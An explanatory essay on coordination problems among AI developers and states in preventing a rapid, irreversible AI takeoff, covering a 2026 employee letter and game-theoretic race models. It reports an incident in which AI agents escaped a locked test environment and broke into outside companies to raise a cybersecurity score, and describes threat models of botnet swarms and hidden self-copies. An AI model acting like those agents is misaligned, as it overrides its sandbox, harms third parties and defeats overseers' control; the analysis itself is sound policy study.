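# Coordination problems in preventing a rapid, irreversible AI takeoff by a harmful or misaligned system

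## What the problem is and who is involved

The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) face a coordination problem. Many of their leaders would like to go more slowly, but none wants to be the only one to do so. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published on 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of the companies' employees warn that AI research may soon be largely automated, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may need more time, but every company and country is under strong competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together do not exist.

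The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to have ready in case a slowdown becomes necessary. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave another reason for signing, which is that the statement helps create common knowledge. A researcher who worries in private does not know whether colleagues at a rival company worry too. Once the names are public, researchers at each company know that the others are worried, and know that the others know this about them, which is close to a precondition for any deal.

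The letter had 1,324 signatories on 2 August, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). They include Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduces a tally from the evening the letter was published. Based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. Senior researchers signed at a much higher rate.

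### The argument in four claims

The case for worrying about coordination is a chain with four links.

1. Rivals race. Each developer goes at full speed because it expects the others to.
2. Progress may become very fast once AI systems do most of the research that produces better AI systems.
3. A single misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals nobody intended it to have, could become impossible to stop.
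4. No institution can yet make all developers slow down or stop.

If all four hold, some developer under pressure will eventually build such a system, there will be little time to notice, and nobody will be able to prevent it.

Each claim in the chain can be doubted separately. As an illustration, someone who gives each of the four claims a probability of 80 percent, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. That is much lower than the probability of any one claim, but still very high for an outcome this bad. The danger can also remain if one of the claims is false. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) argues that humans could lose control of AI systems working inside the companies even if research never speeds up dramatically.

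Most of the evidence that AI companies race each other comes from the companies themselves. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's remark that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so even a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. In *Who Can Say No?* (2026), the reasoning is that a company that pauses alone gives up its position, and possibly years of work, without making the world any safer. There are two reasons to doubt that rivals will race. First, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, show with a formal model that firms may hold back out of self-interest if they fear a shared disaster enough. Second, Amodei claims that competition can also raise standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down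 which safety practice had drawn them to Anthropic, after which those companies took more interest in the practice. But this is a chief executive's account of their own company, and it concerns practices that help with hiring, whereas giving up months of progress is a much larger sacrifice.

Insiders differ in tone about how fast AI is advancing. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation. *Pacing the Frontier* says the size of this effect is hard to predict. A sceptic can accept that AI now does much of the work in AI research and still expect shortages of chips, electricity or good ideas to limit the pace.

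The claim that one system could become unstoppable has the least direct evidence. The nearest case is an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the company's AI agents escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He is extrapolating from one incident, and people might still be able to clean up such a botnet, so the claim that a system could become permanently unstoppable needs further argument.

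The easiest of the four claims to confirm is that no institution could stop everyone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) records that on 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. No Chinese developer is on that list. This gap may not last, however. *Who Can Say No?* points to 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. Even a reader who accepts all four claims could object to closing the gap. Fudenberg and Koh note critics, among them the writer Cory Doctorow, who warn that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the companies already in the lead.

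### Terms

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The term gained a second, broader meaning in September 2026. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that the order makes "Super Intelligence" the US government's preferred term for AI, and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says it replaces "Artificial Intelligence". Federal documents may therefore use the term for any AI, including a spam filter. Writers on AI risk still use the narrower sense.

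A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. The agents in the July incident are a mild example, because OpenAI wanted to measure their skill and they pursued the score instead. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is rapid if it takes months or less. The usual explanation of how a rapid takeoff could happen is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

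Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct, restrict or shut down an AI system. It comes in degrees. Pistillo and colleagues class the incidents of 2026 as "bounded" loss of control, meaning that people could still contain the damage, though perhaps with great difficulty or expense. The point of no return is the moment after which no available human action would restore control, whether or not anyone has noticed. A system that had hidden copies of itself on computers nobody could find might be past that point while still behaving well.

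A coordination failure is an outcome that is worse for everyone than one they could have reached by acting together. At concerts, for example, someone near the front often stands up to see better, and the people behind have to stand too, until the whole audience is standing, less comfortable and with the same view as before. Nobody sits back down because anyone who did so alone would see nothing. The audience can try again after the interval, but AI developers might not get another chance if one of them sets off an irreversible takeoff first.

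### Misuse and misalignment

An AI system that works exactly as designed can still do great harm if a person misuses it, for example to attack a power grid or develop a biological weapon. A misaligned system can do great harm even if no user intends it, so the technical remedies differ. Amodei ties misuse to the safeguards developers put on a model and how they test those safeguards, and loss of control to how carefully they train the model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong.

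The coordination problem is nevertheless the same in both cases. Safeguards and careful training take time and money, so a developer that uses them risks falling behind one that does not. The careful developer bears this whole burden itself, while everyone, including its rivals, shares the benefit. Its precautions also protect it only partly, because an attacker needs just one capable model without safeguards, and one developer's badly trained system can cause harm even if nine others train theirs well.

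Most people can misuse a model only after its developer releases it or someone steals it, so a rule about releases would deal with much of the misuse risk. A misaligned system, however, can do damage before it is released. Pistillo and colleagues stress that companies first use their most capable systems internally, where the systems help to build and test their own successors. A government that looked only at products on sale would miss this internal use.

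### Where the idea came from

The British mathematician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task could also design better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was docile enough to stay under control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligent system might gain a lead large enough to dominate all others, and that a race to be first would tempt developers to skimp on safety. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model,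 for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. Amodei still thinks the proposal made little sense at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers that matter. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and several heads of the leading companies signed it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The employees of 2026, who develop these systems themselves, ask for less than a ban.

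### The parties

Five US companies train most of the world's leading models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Their leaders sound fairly united. Axios reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told reporters in July that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials, and Fudenberg and Koh list Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI as supporters of Amodei's September proposal. Their commercial interests are more mixed. Four days before the employees' statement, a group of companies including Nvidia and Amazon published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The group grew to 235 companies, and Willison lists OpenAI as a later signer. OpenAI also helped to word the employees' statement. The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, but nobody can slow down or recall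 a model once its weights are public. Investors are also involved. By an estimate in Axios, roughly 40 percent of the stock market now depends on AI, and *Who Can Say No?* describes this capital as a bet on speed that keeps the companies from slowing down.

Chinese developers, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, are some months behind US developers. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei's estimate that US models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. This gap limits how long the United States could slow down alone without losing its lead, and most disputes about what to do depend on whether the gap is long enough.

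Governments are involved because companies cannot settle the matter among themselves. Amodei notes that some useful forms of cooperation between companies face legal obstacles and need government support. Only Washington and Beijing have jurisdiction over most of the leading developers, and so far they have taken early steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other. How much more they need to do depends on how long it would take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei believes that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and concludes that a deal with China is probably necessary. A slowdown among democracies might provide most of the time needed if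 Amodei is right, but would provide too little if Lifland is right. Nobody can reliably measure how far off a solution is, so the cautious course is to plan for the longer wait.

Outside evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models and examine the companies' safety practices. They cannot order anyone to stop, but they can supply information that rivals and governments might trust. Such information is scarce. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, complain that companies report on the automation of their research voluntarily and sporadically, and that each company uses its own measures.

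Nearly all states lack a frontier AI developer. A few of them have leverage, such as the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan, which makes most of those chips. The others would share the harm of a catastrophe but have almost no say over whether it happens. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they ignore harm to outsiders. The economists note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms counted some of that harm as their own.

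## Why rivals race when all would prefer restraint

Game theory offers two explanations for why rivals who would all prefer to go slowly can still end up racing. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. Both games can end with everyone racing, so an outsider cannot tell from the race alone which game the rivals are playing. The two games need different remedies, and much of the disagreement about AI policy is about which one developers and governments are playing.

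### The two games in numbers

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, presents a simple model in which two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get a payoff of 0. If only one builds it, that side wins the race, and if both do, each has an even chance of winning. The winner may lose control of its system, which is a catastrophe for both sides. If it keeps control, it gains as much as the loser loses.

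Suppose winning the race is worth 10, losing it −10 and a catastrophe −90. If the chance of losing control is 5 percent, a side that races alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. The other payoffs, calculated the same way, complete a prisoner's dilemma. Each cell lists side 1's payoff first.

| 5 percent risk | Side 2 holds back | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
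| **Side 1 races** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

If side 2 holds back, side 1 gets 5 by racing instead of 0, and if side 2 races, side 1 gets −4.5 by racing instead of −14. Side 2 faces the same payoffs, so both race and get −4.5 each, although each would get 0 if both held back. Promises do not help in this prisoner's dilemma, because a side that fully believed its rival's promise would still gain 5 by breaking its own. An agreement lasts only if somebody can impose a penalty of more than 5 on whoever breaks it.

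Now raise the chance of losing control to 20 percent and leave everything else alone. The result is a trust dilemma.

| 20 percent risk | Side 2 holds back | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 holds back** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **Side 1 races** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A side that races alone now expects −10, so neither wants to race if the other holds back. But if the other races, racing too is still better, at −18 rather than −26. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no side can do better by changing only its own choice. At 5 percent risk, mutual racing is the only equilibrium. At 20 percent, mutual restraint is one too, even with no penalty for racing. With these numbers, each side does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to do so, and by racing otherwise. Assurance that the rival will hold back, for example from inspections,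 can therefore be enough to sustain restraint.

The game changes once the risk of catastrophe is high enough that being the only one to race is no longer worthwhile. If a catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 1/(1 + k). In the example, k is 9, so the threshold is 10 percent. For someone who thinks a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, it is 1 percent.

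This formula does not include the fear of losing, which is the usual argument for racing. The post quotes Hunter Ash, a critic of the AI safety movement, who points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. In the model, the threshold is that high only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. However, a worse outcome for the loser does increase the assurance an agreement has to provide. If the payoff from losing is −50 instead of −10, the game at 20 percent risk remains a trust dilemma, but each side now has to think its rival at least 71 percent likely to hold back before doing so itself.

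Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the post also quotes, expects any arms-control agreement to be unstable, both because parties have an incentive to break out of it and because they fear that others will. In the model, a high enough risk removes the incentive but not the fear.

A reader of the post raised a harder objection. For an individual leader, getting superintelligence quickly might mean living almost indefinitely instead of dying of old age. A leader who thinks this way places an enormous value on winning, which lowers k. The two sides may also disagree about the risk. If side 1 puts it at 20 percent and side 2 at 5 percent, side 2 races whatever side 1 does, and side 1, knowing this, races as well.

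Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, find a similar dividing line for two countries. Their study for RAND, a US research organisation, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country develops it at a baseline pace or accelerates by moving resources away from reducing risks. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both pay a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline pace against an accelerating rival wins with probability x, which is below one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

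(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and in a trust dilemma, which the RAND study calls a coordination game, if the left side is smaller. The left side is what a country expects to gain by being the only one to accelerate. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25 the gain is 2, so a shared cost of 1 produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 a trust dilemma. Despite its title, then, the study leaves open which game the United States and China are in.

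Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to bring a decisive military advantage should also expect a race to build it to risk war between great powers and loss of control over the technology. States that care most about survival would then prefer mutual restraint to winning the race, so they face a trust dilemma. This argument is persuasive for a government that already takes loss of control seriously, but a government that doubts the danger can accept the military premise and still want to race.

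### How much safety a racing team gives up

Developers decide how careful to be as well as whether to race, but the tables show only the second decision. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the first, with several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability between 0 and μ, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

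A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a higher μ makes skill matter more compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most one point to a team's score in the race, which is decisive if capabilities range from 0 to 1 but rarely matters if they range from 0 to 10.

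How careful the teams are depends on what they know, and Armstrong and his co-authors solve the model for three conditions.

With no information, teams do not know anyone's capability, including their own. Suppose n teams all choose the same safety level s, and one considers lowering its own by a small amount d. This raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's success. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds d to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety if that number exceeds 1. Adding teams reduces safety because each team is then less likely to win anyway and has less to lose by lowering its safety level.

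With private information, each team knows only its own capability and chooses a safety level equal to that capability divided by en − e + 1, again up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore take more risk than stronger ones.

When information is public, every team knows the others' capabilities, and only the capability gap Δ between the top two teams matters. Suppose the leader chooses safety level s, its probability of avoiding disaster. To catch up, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which would also be its expected payoff from winning. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between the teams. The two payoffs are equal at s = Δ/e, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to catch up. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader ahead by 0.6 runs a 40 percent risk of disaster, and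 a leader ahead by only 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk.

The formulas give the following risks of disaster for μ = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Adding teams makes every case in the table more dangerous, and reducing enmity makes most of them safer. But extra teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because the winner is more likely to be a strong team that has no need to take risks. At μ = 10 and e = 1, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent.

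More surprisingly, teams in the model can become more dangerous when they know more about their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare when skill varies widely. Two teams that know they are close both take risks even if both are strong, and close races are much more common than races in which every team is weak. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers effectively knew neither their own capability nor their rivals', because nobody knew how hard the problem was. The leading developers of 2026 release models every few months and outsiders compare them at once, so the developers know that they are close, which is the worst position in the model.

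### When more information helps

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. In *Racing to the Precipice* the highest score always wins. Here, a state whose score is ahead by some lead wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

where exp(z) means 2.718 to the power z, and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time. At m = 50 it wins 99 percent of the time, which is close to the older model.

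Cutting corners helps less when luck matters more, so less decisive races are usually safer. Luck also changes the effect of information. In the example that Emery-Xu et al. plot, with μ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information when the decisiveness of the race, m, is above 6, and safer when it is below 6. States that know they are far apart in capability compete less at any level of decisiveness, while states that know they are close cut corners only if a small lead is likely to decide the race. A race in which states don't know even their own capabilities is never more dangerous than one in which they do.

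The Cold War supplies examples. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force did not know the real number, believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and pushed for a rapid build-up. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy made that race worse. When the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, the US government gave new priority to a satellite programme it had neglected. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without setting off a race, since its rivals did not know they had fallen behind. These cases fit the model well, but a few examples chosen to illustrate it cannot confirm it.

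The atomic bomb shows how decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast fairly accurately when they would have a bomb, and they were spending heavily to get it sooner. If AI developers come to believe that they know how to build superintelligence and need only do it faster than their rivals, the model predicts the same change in behaviour.

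Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser can cause a disaster, for instance because both sides run dangerous tests. The more the loser's precautions matter compared with the winner's, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state relies partly on the other to prevent a disaster. AI development seems closer to this than to a race in which only the winner's system can do harm.

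### When pausing is in a state's own interest

In both of these models, a disaster is never worse than seeing a hated rival win. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow it to be much worse, and ask when a selfish state would pause. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the mathematics is easy to check. Two states each choose once between pausing and racing. The model has five quantities:

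- The capability gap Δ is the leader's advantage over the laggard. At Δ = 0 they are level.
- The winner's advantage W runs from 0 to 1. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, so at W = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost C is how bad an uncontrolled superintelligence would be, in units of a safe win. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
- The uncertainty σ says how much luck affects the result.
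- The safety level s is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for a state that races, so a racing winner has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

and the laggard with probability 1 − P. A state that races against a pausing rival gains 1 − s, or 0.15, on the same scale as the capability gap. Dividing this by σ gives the race boost B = (1 − s)/σ. A state that would win with probability P if both made the same choice therefore wins with probability P/(P + (1 − P) exp(−B)) if it alone races, and P/(P + (1 − P) exp(B)) if it alone pauses. This is the same curve as in the work on luck and information, with 1/σ in place of m.

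The expected utility of state i, facing state j, is

(chance that i wins) × [sᵢ − (1 − sᵢ)C] + (chance that i loses) × [sⱼ(1 − W) − (1 − sⱼ)C].

To find out when a state should pause, set its utility from pausing equal to its utility from racing and solve for C. There are two answers, because the rival may be pausing or racing. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, which is 1 − P for the leader and P for the laggard. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too once C reaches the cooperation threshold:

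C = W/(1 − s) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1.

If its rival races, it should pause only once C reaches the unilateral-break threshold:

C = sW/(1 − s) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1.

Both thresholds rise with q, so the state that is more likely to lose needs a greater fear of catastrophe before it will pause.

### A worked example

With W = 1, s = 0.85 and σ = 0.1, the race boost B is 0.15/0.1 = 1.5. If the states are level, q is 0.5. The cooperation threshold is then 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or about 1.59, and the unilateral-break threshold is 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or about 8.86. If one state leads by 0.2, it wins 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, and the thresholds move apart.

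| State | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral-break threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Either state, no gap | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | −0.38 | 1.35 |
| Laggard, gap of 0.2 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

If two states are evenly matched and C = 1, each gets 0.50 if both pause but could get 0.57 by racing alone, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Roussel and his co-authors call a situation in which mutual racing is the only stable outcome Preemption. At C = 2, racing alone brings only 0.45, less than the 0.50 each gets if both pause. A state that pauses while its rival races gets −0.06, and if both race, each gets 0.125. This is a trust dilemma, and mutual restraint is possible. When C is above 8.86, each state pauses even if the other races, a situation named Safe Harmony.

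When C is between 1.59 and 8.86, the trust a state needs before pausing varies widely. At C = 2, it should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will, but at C = 4 it needs to be only 31 percent sure. The payoffs from the LessWrong post correspond to C = 4, since a catastrophe is 80 points worse than losing and winning is 20 points better. A modest increase in fear of catastrophe does little more than make a deal possible, while a larger one makes it fairly robust.

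Now suppose one state leads by 0.2, with C still at 2. The leader is above both of its thresholds, so it pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard is below both of its own, so it races, which raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Roussel et al. call this Subversion. The chance of catastrophe is 0.38 × 0.15, or about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both states raced. The leader pauses out of self-interest, since its payoff against a racing laggard is 0.51 if it pauses and 0.45 if it races.

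With these settings, a trust dilemma can exist only if the gap is smaller than about 0.13. At a gap of 0.2, both states race if C is below 1.35, only the laggard races if C is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause if C is higher. So a clear lead makes trust less important, but also gives the laggard a reason to gamble.

The laggard's decision depends heavily on how much it would lose by coming second. If this loss, W, falls below about 0.66, the laggard pauses as well. Using a different model, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) similarly find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable. A leader can therefore discourage a reckless challenger by making defeat less frightening, for example with a credible promise to share the benefits.

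Evenly matched states also find it easier to pause if less is at stake or luck matters more. Lowering W to 0.7 cuts their cooperation threshold from 1.59 to 0.81, and doubling σ to 0.2 cuts it to 0.76.

### How much the result depends on its assumptions

The 15 percent risk is a judgment that Roussel and his co-authors base on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 people, between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disasters on this scale. The model requires an estimate of how much more dangerous racing is than pausing, but none of the figures they give measures this. With a 5 percent risk, the cooperation threshold for level states rises to 2.93, so at C = 2 these states are back in a prisoner's dilemma. The model also assumes that taking a smaller risk gives a state a smaller advantage in speed. If a 5 percent risk gave the same advantage as a 15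 percent risk, the threshold would be 6.77.

In the model, a state that "pauses" takes every precaution but can still win, so two pausing states are in a careful race that one of them will win safely. This is much more attractive to a leader than a moratorium in which nobody wins. If a true halt is instead worth 0.5 to each state, and a state that breaks it alone is sure to win, the cooperation threshold is 2.33 for both states, and even the leader would race at C = 2. The model therefore supports careful development more strongly than it supports a complete halt.

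The case for restraint also depends on whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer while the other races. In Roussel's model it does, because the careful state might win. In the Abraham and colleagues model, both countries suffer the full harm as soon as either accelerates, so a country that expects its rival to accelerate always accelerates too. The same is true in the LessWrong model unless catastrophe is certain. A country has a reason to show restraint alone if it can stay competitive while being careful, but if restraint would mean dropping out of the race, it has to wait for an agreement.

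Most of these models have only two players, both states, whereas half a dozen or more developers could set off a catastrophe. *Racing to the Precipice* shows that extra teams usually raise the risk. They also make trust harder. If a developer is 90 percent sure that each of five rivals will hold back, and the rivals act independently, it can be only 59 percent sure that all five will.

States also play Roussel's game only once, while real developers can watch each other and react. Abraham and his co-authors tried a version with many rounds, each of which may produce AGI. Suppose that in the earlier prisoner's dilemma, with a shared cost of 1, each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, both countries keep to the baseline pace as long as this earns each of them at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the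 chance is 50 percent, they need at least 1.0 more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. If countries can instead detect a defection and punish it by accelerating forever afterwards, and AGI is still far off, mutual restraint can hold as long as it earns more per round than mutual racing.

Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research. Their main result compares the risk of disaster with the extra profit growth from racing. Suppose racing adds 20 percentage points a year to a firm's profit growth if its rival races too, and 50 points if the rival's speed does not change. If the effective risk of disaster is below about 20 percent a year, firms cannot sustain restraint. Between 20 and 50 percent, they may end up either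 racing or pacing themselves. Universal racing stops being stable only above 50 percent. Both thresholds are very high, and they rise with faster profit growth and fall with faster progress in safety research.

Their firms also benefit from transparency, because if a firm can hide its best model for long enough, it can build up a lead before its rival responds, and restraint may collapse. This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, but the two results concern different uses of information. Teams that cannot cooperate use it only to work out how much safety they can sacrifice, while firms that are already holding back use it to check that the others are doing the same. Publishing the exact standings of a close race could therefore do harm before there is an agreement but help preserve one afterwards. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) likewise finds that when the danger is high relative to profits,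 firms want to stop only if their rivals stop. If they cannot monitor each other properly, they end up in a war of attrition, each waiting for the other to stop first.

In some models, fear of catastrophe does not lead to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which rivals deploy a system early even though they expect to be worse off, because waiting is worth little if the winner takes everything. In this model, a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) suggests the opposite for dangers that accumulate over time, which could create conditions for cooperation. Whether greater danger deters or intensifies a race thus depends on how the model represents the value of waiting, and observations of real AI races have not settled the question.

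Even if fear does help, it has to grow relative to the perceived benefit of winning, because C compares the harm of a catastrophe with that benefit. Roussel and his co-authors argue that C is rising in the minds of decision-makers, citing open letters, opinion polls and the new government institutes for AI safety. But if leaders become both more frightened of superintelligence and more impressed by what it could do for them, C may not change. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven about the same model, concedes that current investment suggests the major powers still think the benefits of racing outweigh the costs.

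Finally, a state's choices are shaped by actors with different interests. US presidents face elections, and companies within a country race each other whatever their government prefers. Rival states may also have different goals. Abraham et al. mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models. If so, China is less tempted to race than a symmetric model implies.

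People may not weigh risks as the models assume. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, matched 338 participants in pairs for a race of at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe one moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players took just as many risks when the maximum was 60 percent as when it was 90 percent. Their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices, but their opponent's behaviour did. In the fullest analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8, and players who were behind took more risks than players who were ahead.

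The researchers had not planned these last comparisons in advance. The experiment also does not test how people react to a shared catastrophe, because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Still, it gives some reason to think that warning a racer of greater risk may achieve less than showing it that its rival has slowed down.

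## What a racer stands to gain, and why one failure harms everyone

Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how much the winner gains compared with what everyone loses if a system escapes control. Advocates and critics of racing disagree widely about the size of the gain and the loss, and about how well a careful developer can protect itself from a careless rival.

### The case for racing

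Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a country with superintelligence would in effect have billions of automated scientists and engineers, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost at least 20,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and might even allow a country to destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. If AI research speeds up enough, a lead of a few months might be enough. A lead large enough to dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage.

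Fear of losing also motivates racers. Aschenbrenner expects China to be able to compete by building power plants and data centres faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. A defeat might be permanent, because a dictator with superintelligence could remove the threat of coups and uprisings by replacing soldiers and police with obedient machines.

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead makes AI development safer. A country two years ahead, unlike one only two months ahead, could stop for six months at the most dangerous point or devote much of its computing power to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He expects any treaty signed during a close race to break down, so he would wait to make a deal until the United States is clearly going to win. The United States could then promise China non-interference and a share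 of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting safety rules.

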